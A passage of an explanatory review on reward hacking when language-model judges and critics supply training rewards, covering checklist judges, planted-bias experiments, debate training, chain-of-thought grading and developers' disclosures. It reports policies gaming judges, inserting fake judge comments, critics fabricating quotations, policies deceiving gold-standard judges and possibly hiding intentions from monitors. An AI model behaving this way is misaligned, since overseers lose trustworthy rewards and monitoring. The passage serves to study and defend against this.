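Some of the stronger judge's apparent errors may be the panel's mistakes. The researchers compared all the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 decisions per subject. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 on macro-F1, a measure that balances accuracy on items met and items missed, which was within the panel members' range of 79 to 81. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The experts' labels support the ranking of the two training judges but give little reason to trust a panel member over GPT-OSS-120B.

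### A warning sign that needs no judge

Three expensive judges are impractical for many training runs, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the checklist in the policy's prompt and sampled ten responses. They then compared the probabilities that the policy assigned to those responses with and without the checklist:

gap = average log-probability per token without the checklist − average with it

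The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy, when it can't see the checklist, becomes more likely to write what it would write if it could.

In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising until the end of training or nearly so, so developers could not have used it to tell when to stop. They could use the gap instead, although the researchers tested it on only a few runs of one kind.

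In the same experiment, the untrained policy scored 0.75 on the medical questions by the panel's grades when it had the checklist in its prompt. That was about twice the best score the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached without the checklist. The policy apparently had more trouble working out what the checklist required than writing it.

### What the checklist leaves out

A stronger judge can't penalise a fault that the checklist doesn't mention. To measure this problem, the researchers compared responses from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B and the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklists, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

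Without checklists, the panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The checklists help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. Facts that belong in an answer are easy to list, but nobody can list every possible error or digression. During training, the average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The policy met more of the items about content (from 27.6% to 42.5% by weight), but slightly fewer of those about correctness and faults (from 51.6% to 49.6%).

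The size of the decline depends partly on how the researchers instructed the panel. The panel scored factual correctness by the number of errors, so a long response would score lower than a short one with the same share of wrong claims. The instructions also said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate response. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it works against the kind of response the checklists encouraged. On HealthBench's prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

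Training with a better judge still led to smaller drops in rating. In a comparison scored only by GPT-5.4, training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, while training with GPT-OSS-120B lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. The science model trained with GPT-OSS-120B still won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, so the exact differences could change in another run.

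Adding items about faults during training would address the omissions directly, as the method that compares pairs of responses does. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes other safeguards. Its method checks items with programs where possible, shows the judge only the information needed for each item, and keeps the scores distinct when combining them. These steps should reduce judging errors, but they can't add a missing item.

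### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell when hacking begins because the judge has many biases and nobody knows the true quality of every response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One gives an ordinary checklist score, and the other checks for a planted feature:

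reward = checklist score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The feature adds 0.5 to the reward, so a response with a checklist score of 0.6 and the feature earns 1.1, more than a response that scores 0.9 without it. The researchers record the checklist score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the policy starts earning its reward from the feature.

The start is the point where the bonus makes up a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature is common among the highest-scoring responses. Any threshold is partly arbitrary, so the date used is the most frequent one across 12 combinations of thresholds. Most runs had a clear starting point, but in one the estimates ranged from step 301 to step 443.

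The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four planted biases on each of two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medicine. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs:

| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | A rigid format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
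| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | A polite or reassuring tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The last column gives IFBench scores for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench scores for the others. Every hacked policy scored lower than the policy trained without a planted bias, which reached 33.3 on IFBench and 47.4 on HealthBench. Two of the hacked policies still beat the untrained model's 42.8 on HealthBench. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, several hacked policies lost little or nothing.

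The odds ratio measures whether the feature was already associated with good responses during the first 60 steps, and a ratio of 1 means no association. If self-praise appears in 10% of good responses and 20% of the others, the ratio is (0.1 / 0.9) / (0.2 / 0.8), or about 0.44.

Hacking generally started earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good responses also reinforces features that often appear in them, which makes those features common enough for the policy to exploit. Self-praise was less common in good responses, so it took longer to spread, but it eventually caused the largest loss on both datasets.

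Some features are also harder to produce. When asked to include each one, Qwen3-4B produced the rigid format only 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. That may explain why the format spread slowly once hacking had begun. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast it spread.

These patterns are tentative because they come from only six runs. Real biases are also rarely so simple, since a judge may favour several features at once and only in certain contexts.

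### Finding the start from the training log

Developers usually have only the prompts, responses, checklists and total scores. The CHERRL team built an AI agent to work out from these when hacking began. The agent compares early and late responses, looks for a feature that has become more common, tests the idea with calculations, and narrows down the starting point.

On the six hacked runs, the best version was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the run with the rigid format, where the date was uncertain anyway. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by an average of 33 steps with the same Qwen model and by 45 to 70 with Claude models. The specialised procedure therefore helped, although all these agents found some hacking in every run.

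Simpler monitors did much worse. They read the policy's reasoning and answers for three examples at each of 16 fixed points, and missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Showing them the scores didn't help. A reassuring final sentence looks harmless in a single response, and the problem becomes visible only when the same kind of sentence appears across responses.

The test doesn't measure false alarms, because Wang and colleagues left out the two runs without hacking. The agent also had the complete log of a finished run. A monitor that has to stop a run in progress would have less evidence, and a false alarm could waste an expensive training run.

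### Adding a critic that argues against the policy

In debate training, a critic points out a response's faults to the judge during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition maths problems. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Their method has three roles:

1. Alice, the policy, writes a solution.
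2. Bob, the critic, reads it and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It votes eight times.

The rewards are

Alice's reward = share of votes in her favour

Bob's reward = 1 − Alice's reward

If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The same model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family, plays both roles and learns from both. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't change during training. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy. The judge may be wrong, whereas in RLAC an outside check confirms the critic's objection.

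Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Alice used authoritative language, claimed that problems were flawed, and inserted comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, such comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

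With Bob, the judge stayed about as accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy remained near its peak.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain is only about two points, but the fact that it lasts may matter more than its size. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a policy that stays near its peak is much safer to train.

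Part of the difference may come from slower training. To keep debate stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Both changes could delay hacking even if Bob's critiques were useless. Training Alice without Bob at the same reduced rate would help separate the effect of slower training from the effect of the critiques.

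Debate also helped with a weaker judge. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, which made it easier to exploit. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice reply to him helped further, bringing her accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the reply did not help.

In another experiment, the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one, and the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than before. A fixed critic was no better than no critic, so Bob apparently has to keep learning as Alice changes.

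### Why the critic stopped improving

Bob's reward depended on defeating Alice, even when her answer was right. In most runs, his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because conceding reduced his reward. He pointed out steps Alice had skipped, which was often useful, but he also complained about trivial ambiguities in the questions. With the weaker judge, he made up quotations and bluffed about errors.

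When the researchers set no word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake properly. The researchers think that a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it.

Pairing versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training showed when each role stopped improving. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for about the first 40%. After that, neither made consistent progress.

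To find out what was holding Bob back, Kenton and colleagues then used the answer key to train him in two separate experiments, keeping Alice fixed. He learned to judge her answers reasonably well when rewarded for judging them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. Bob could often tell whether an answer was right but had trouble convincing the judge, which may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal or may have changed its assessment too rarely.

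A study by Wells and colleagues, which the DeepMind paper discusses, found that debate improved the solver's accuracy while the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. That study used easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training, and limited the length of the model's reasoning. Debate therefore seems sensitive to how well the roles are matched. Both studies used maths, where every answer is right or wrong. Stopping a critic from misleading the judge could be much harder when the judge has to compare essays.

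### Does a critic's better ranking survive as a reward?

*RRC* trained a critic and a scalar model on the same preference labels, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The critic was clearly better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of that advantage disappeared when each was used to supply the rewards for training a policy.

The usual way of turning a critic's verdict into a number may be responsible. The reward is the probability that the critic prefers the new response to a reference response, and a written critique pushes that probability close to 0 or 1. *RRC* instead has the critic compare the policy's responses with one another and rewards each response by the number of comparisons it wins. Four responses in a clear order would receive 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the verdicts form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), *RRC* overrides the comparisons with the least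 support.

Compared with rewards based on probabilities, this raised the policy's score from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2. It also raised the score on MMLU-Redux from 52.9% to 57.3%. MMLU-Redux tests knowledge with fixed answers, so language models' preferences in style can't explain that gain. The critic can also compare the responses with a few fixed ones to save computation.

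Four responses in a clear order always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether they are almost equal or far apart, so the number of wins does not reflect how much better one response is than another, as the paper claims it does. The method may therefore reward trivial differences when all the responses are good, which could give the policy another weakness to exploit.

### Do critics that reason first resist exploitation?

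*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning judges under long training. The team, from Meta and Yale, is separate from the one behind DeepSeek-GRM. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as a gold-standard judge and used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of these gave a score immediately, much as a scalar model does. Others first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning, then trained with GRPO, which rewarded them more the closer their score was to the gold-standard score.

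After this training, the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold standard about equally often, but policies trained with the immediate judges showed reward hacking, with rewards rising while gold-standard scores fell. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned high gold-standard scores, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters produced a higher-scoring policy than an immediate judge with 14 billion.

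Longer reasoning helped further. Giving the non-reasoning judges checklists written by the gold-standard model did not prevent the problem. The reasoning judges worked less well when they were trained with GRPO alone, without access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning. The debate experiments also suggest that reasoning helps, because the policy exploited the judge faster after the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and shortened its responses.

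However, when Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the policies had got their high scores by deceiving the gold-standard judge too, even though the researchers had already added a rule to its instructions to guard against such responses. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard v2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of the creative writing comparisons and ranked above much more capable models. Text with no useful content can sway some judges.

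Reasoning therefore helped the smaller judges avoid mistakes that the gold-standard judge could detect, but not mistakes that it shared. The result also weakens other evidence from language-model judges, including EnGRICH's gains on the same creative writing test. A policy trained against a critic could improve its score on such a test by writing better or by exploiting a weakness common to many judges, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. Liu and colleagues discovered the deception only by reading the responses.

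## Which developers train their released models with generative critics?

DeepSeek and NVIDIA state in their technical reports that they trained models they released with rewards from generative critics. OpenAI has used language models to score responses during training, and Anthropic uses its Claude models to rank them. It is unclear from the accounts of those two systems whether the judging model writes a critique before giving its verdict.

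### DeepSeek's policy judges itself

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek separates tasks that a program can check, such as code with test cases, from tasks that are hard to verify. For the hard-to-verify tasks, DeepSeek replaced the usual scalar reward model with a critic that evaluates the policy's responses, and used rubrics to guide the training data. The same network writes the responses and judges them, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both.

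DeepSeek argues that the network's reasoning ability carries over to its judging, which makes the scores robust and means that only a small, varied set of human annotations is needed. Another plausible advantage is that the critic can improve along with the policy. In the RLAC experiments, a frozen critic became less effective as the policy changed. But a network may also score its own work too generously, as DeepSeek had found with the proof writer in DeepSeekMath-V2.

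DeepSeek describes the V4 critic in one paragraph, without giving accuracy figures or mentioning any failures. It also doesn't say who wrote the rubrics, how many human annotations it used, or what reward trained the critic's judgments. DeepSeek calls the critic a GRM, the same term it used for its 2025 research critic, DeepSeek-GRM, but doesn't say whether V4 uses the same method.

The critic's effect on the released model also seems to be indirect. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for different domains, and it describes the critic as part of that stage. It then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes responses and is trained to match the probabilities a specialist assigns to each word. If the critic rewarded a bad habit in a specialist, the final model could pick it up without ever being scored by the critic.

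A later report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), doesn't mention a generative reward model in its account of post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. DeepSeek may still have used one. The company says it introduced no new training algorithms. The final stage also used more than 40 teacher models from different points in development, and a critic may have trained some of them. DeepSeek credits "essentially all of the observed gains" to better training tasks and environments.

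Language models did review those tasks. For coding, one agent built a task, several others attempted it, and another inspected it for factual errors, mismatched tests and ways to cheat. If the inspector found a problem, another agent repaired the task. The model's criticism improved the task that produces the reward but didn't supply the reward itself. Replacing a critic with a program doesn't eliminate reward hacking. DeepSeek still frequently saw agents attempt it, and some exploited software vulnerabilities or found leaked answers on servers that supply software packages.

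### What NVIDIA's critics read and learn from

NVIDIA discloses much more. It used generative critics to train all three sizes of Nemotron 3, its family of open language models, and describes the critics in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

| Released model | The critic started from | Training data for the critic | Accepts principles? | What the critic's scores trained |
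|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | An early version of Ultra | A larger, updated set of preferences | Yes | A chat specialist, which then taught Ultra |
| Super | Qwen3-235B | HelpSteer3, chatbot comparisons by users, newer human preferences | Yes | Super, alongside other tasks and in a separate final stage |
| Nano | Qwen3-235B | HelpSteer3, chatbot comparisons by users, synthetic safety data | No | Nano, in a separate final stage |

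Each critic reads the conversation and two candidate responses. It reasons about them, scores each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and then gives a ranking from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). For Nano's critic, NVIDIA used GRPO with the reward

reward = −10 × (1 if the format is invalid, otherwise 0) − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in ranking|

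In the ice example, suppose the annotators gave A a 3, B a 4, and the pair a ranking of 4, meaning that B is slightly better. A critic that predicts all three numbers correctly gets 0, the highest possible reward. One that predicts 4, 4 and 3 gets −2. The formula penalizes large errors more than small ones, unlike a reward based only on making the right choice.

The reward is still an outcome reward, and it ignores the reasons annotators wrote in HelpSteer3. NVIDIA shows that the critic's accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench rose steadily during training, but this accuracy measures only the critic's verdicts.

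NVIDIA first used principles with Super, to guide the model's behaviour on safety and on questions about its own identity. With Ultra, it also used them to help fix weaknesses between rounds of training. NVIDIA tested the chat specialist after each round, collected new data for its weak points, and could give the critic principles aimed at those points without retraining the critic. When the critic receives several principles, it scores the responses on each one and then overall, but only the overall scores become rewards. A response could therefore fail one principle and still earn a high reward, depending on how the critic weighs them.

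Ultra's critic is the easiest for outsiders to examine, because NVIDIA released it along with the model. In an example from the critic's model card (NVIDIA, 2026), a user asks about the weather in Los Angeles. In one response the assistant admits that it has no live data, and in the other it describes the usual temperatures. The supplied principle requires the assistant to admit the lack of live data. Anyone with at least eight of NVIDIA's recent data-centre processors, the minimum needed to run the critic, could reverse that principle and see whether the verdict changes.

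### Turning the comparisons into rewards

Nano generated 16 responses to each prompt. NVIDIA arranged them in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16 judgments instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response appeared once in first position and once in second, and its reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores. If both responses in a comparison got the same score, NVIDIA used the ranking to break the tie. For instance, two scores of 4 with a ranking of 3 became 4.5 for the first response and 3.5 for the second.

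This saves a lot of computation, but each reward depends on only two judgments, so a response could get a higher reward just because it was compared with weak ones. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same recipe for the critic but compared all pairs to improve the training signal. For 16 responses, that would take 7.5 times as many judgments.

As Nano trained on the critic's scores, its output quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. NVIDIA distinguishes this growth from reward hacking because the critic received only the final answer, so the extra reasoning couldn't directly raise the score. The reasoning presumably grew because longer reasoning sometimes led to slightly better answers and the reward didn't penalize length. NVIDIA judged much of the extra reasoning unnecessary for ordinary chat requests.

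The company added a length adjustment, calculated separately for the reasoning and the answer:

w = 1 − (length − shortest in group) / (longest in group − shortest in group)

adjustment = 0.5 × (w − group average of w)

If three responses contain 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens of reasoning, their values of w are 1, 0.75 and 0, and the adjustments are about +0.21, +0.08 and −0.29. The adjustments in a group add up to zero, so they don't lower the average reward for a prompt that needs long reasoning. But the shortest response always gains 0.5 relative to the longest, even if they differ by only a few tokens.

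Together, the two adjustments can reverse the critic's ranking. A response that scores 3.5 and has the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer will beat one that scores 4.4 and is the longest in both. NVIDIA also added 0.5 for the shortest reasoning in the group and 0.5 for the shortest answer, but only if the critic scored the response in the top fifth. That condition prevents the bonus from rewarding short but poor answers, though it doesn't apply to the basic adjustments.

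NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy. The adjustment also covers the final answer, which the critic does read, so it would partly offset any preference the critic has for long answers. NVIDIA doesn't report whether the critic has one.

### Why Ultra needed a larger critic

NVIDIA reports that as its models became more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable than the model being trained. Critics that reason before judging reduced the problem, but NVIDIA writes that "substantial failure cases still remain". It doesn't describe those cases or say how common they were.

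NVIDIA responded by training the critic on more data and building it from Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. The critic used for Super and Nano had 235 billion. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, policies gained far more undeserved credit from a weak judge than from a strong one, which supports NVIDIA's choice. But Liu and colleagues found that policies could learn to deceive even a strong judge. A critic built from the same model as the policy may also share its blind spots. NVIDIA gives no exploitation rates for the old and new critics, so it is unclear how much the larger one helped.

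Like DeepSeek-V4, Ultra learned from the critic through distillation. The critic's scores trained a chat specialist, and Ultra then wrote its own responses and learned from the specialist's view of each word. In simplified form, the training signal is

advantage of a word = log(specialist's probability) − log(Ultra's probability)

If the specialist gives a word a probability of 0.6 and Ultra gives it 0.3, the advantage is about +0.69 and training makes the word more likely. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the advantage is about −1.39 and training makes the word less likely. NVIDIA combined specialists in software, search, safety and other subjects in the same way, which makes it harder to trace any of the finished model's behavior to the chat critic.

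NVIDIA also used criticism from sources other than the chat critic. It trained its science and mathematics specialist to imitate examples that included reviews of proofs and reviews of those reviews, written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro using the DeepSeekMath-V2 method. Nano and Super had separate tasks in which language models or rubrics checked whether a response followed complicated instructions.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

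OpenAI's graders became public partly because OpenAI accidentally used them to grade the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers, in some of the training for its recent models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside AI safety group Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's account of the incident. It describes the graders as language models that read transcripts and produce scores, which help determine the reward.

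Developers read the chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks good, the policy may learn to hide its intentions, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's analysis presents evidence that the training hadn't damaged monitoring, and the Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. NVIDIA avoided the risk by showing Nano's critic only the final answer, but this left the length of the reasoning unchecked.

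The review establishes that OpenAI uses language models to supply rewards, but a model can produce a score without first writing a critique. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says these models can reason about its written safety policies when answering risky requests, through a method called deliberative alignment. A grader could apply the same policies, but OpenAI's statement describes how the released models reason and doesn't specify what input a grader receives or how it was trained.

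Anthropic is more open about its principles than about its graders. It published the full text of *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave. According to *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training. Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic says this material can help train later versions.

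Claude's rankings resemble the comparisons in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, but the company says its approach has changed considerably since then. In the announcement, Anthropic didn't specify whether the new rankings are used to train a scalar model, a critic or the policy directly, or how often they agree with people's rankings.

A constitution can also influence a model without a grader. In experiments on preventing harmful behaviour, Anthropic trained a base model on synthetic documents, including fiction and texts about who Claude is. The model learns by predicting the words in these documents, so no one has to score its responses.

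Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes tests in which Claude, acting as an agent, sometimes took harmful actions. Anthropic considered whether faulty rewards had encouraged this behaviour and concluded that it came largely from the model's initial training on text, and that later training had failed to suppress it. The vast majority of the alignment data used to train Claude 4 was ordinary chats in which the model used no tools. Even an accurate critic might not have prevented the harmful actions, because it would have had no harmful tool use to penalise in those chats.

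### How much of the result is due to the critic?

The reports on released models give little evidence of how much a generative critic helps, because developers change many things at once. Nano averaged 67.7 on Arena-Hard v2, compared with 57.8 for a Qwen3 model of similar size. Its critic may have contributed to that lead, but the models also differ in architecture, data and other training. On the creative writing part of the same test, Nano scored 63.2 and Qwen3 scored 66.0. GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons, and Liu and colleagues' policies had learned to get undeservedly high scores from that judge too.

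To measure the critic's contribution, a developer would have to train the same policy twice on the same prompts, once with the critic and once with a scalar model fitted to the same labels. NVIDIA ran a controlled comparison for the order of Nano's training tasks but reports none for its critic, and it doesn't separate the critic's effect from that of the length adjustment. DeepSeek says its critic achieves "superior performance" but doesn't give results for a version trained with a scalar model.

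Such a comparison would be expensive for a very large model, and the critic's effect may depend on the rest of the training. Developers could still run it on a smaller model, or publish an exploitation rate like the one Mahmoud and colleagues calculated, which doesn't require a second policy.
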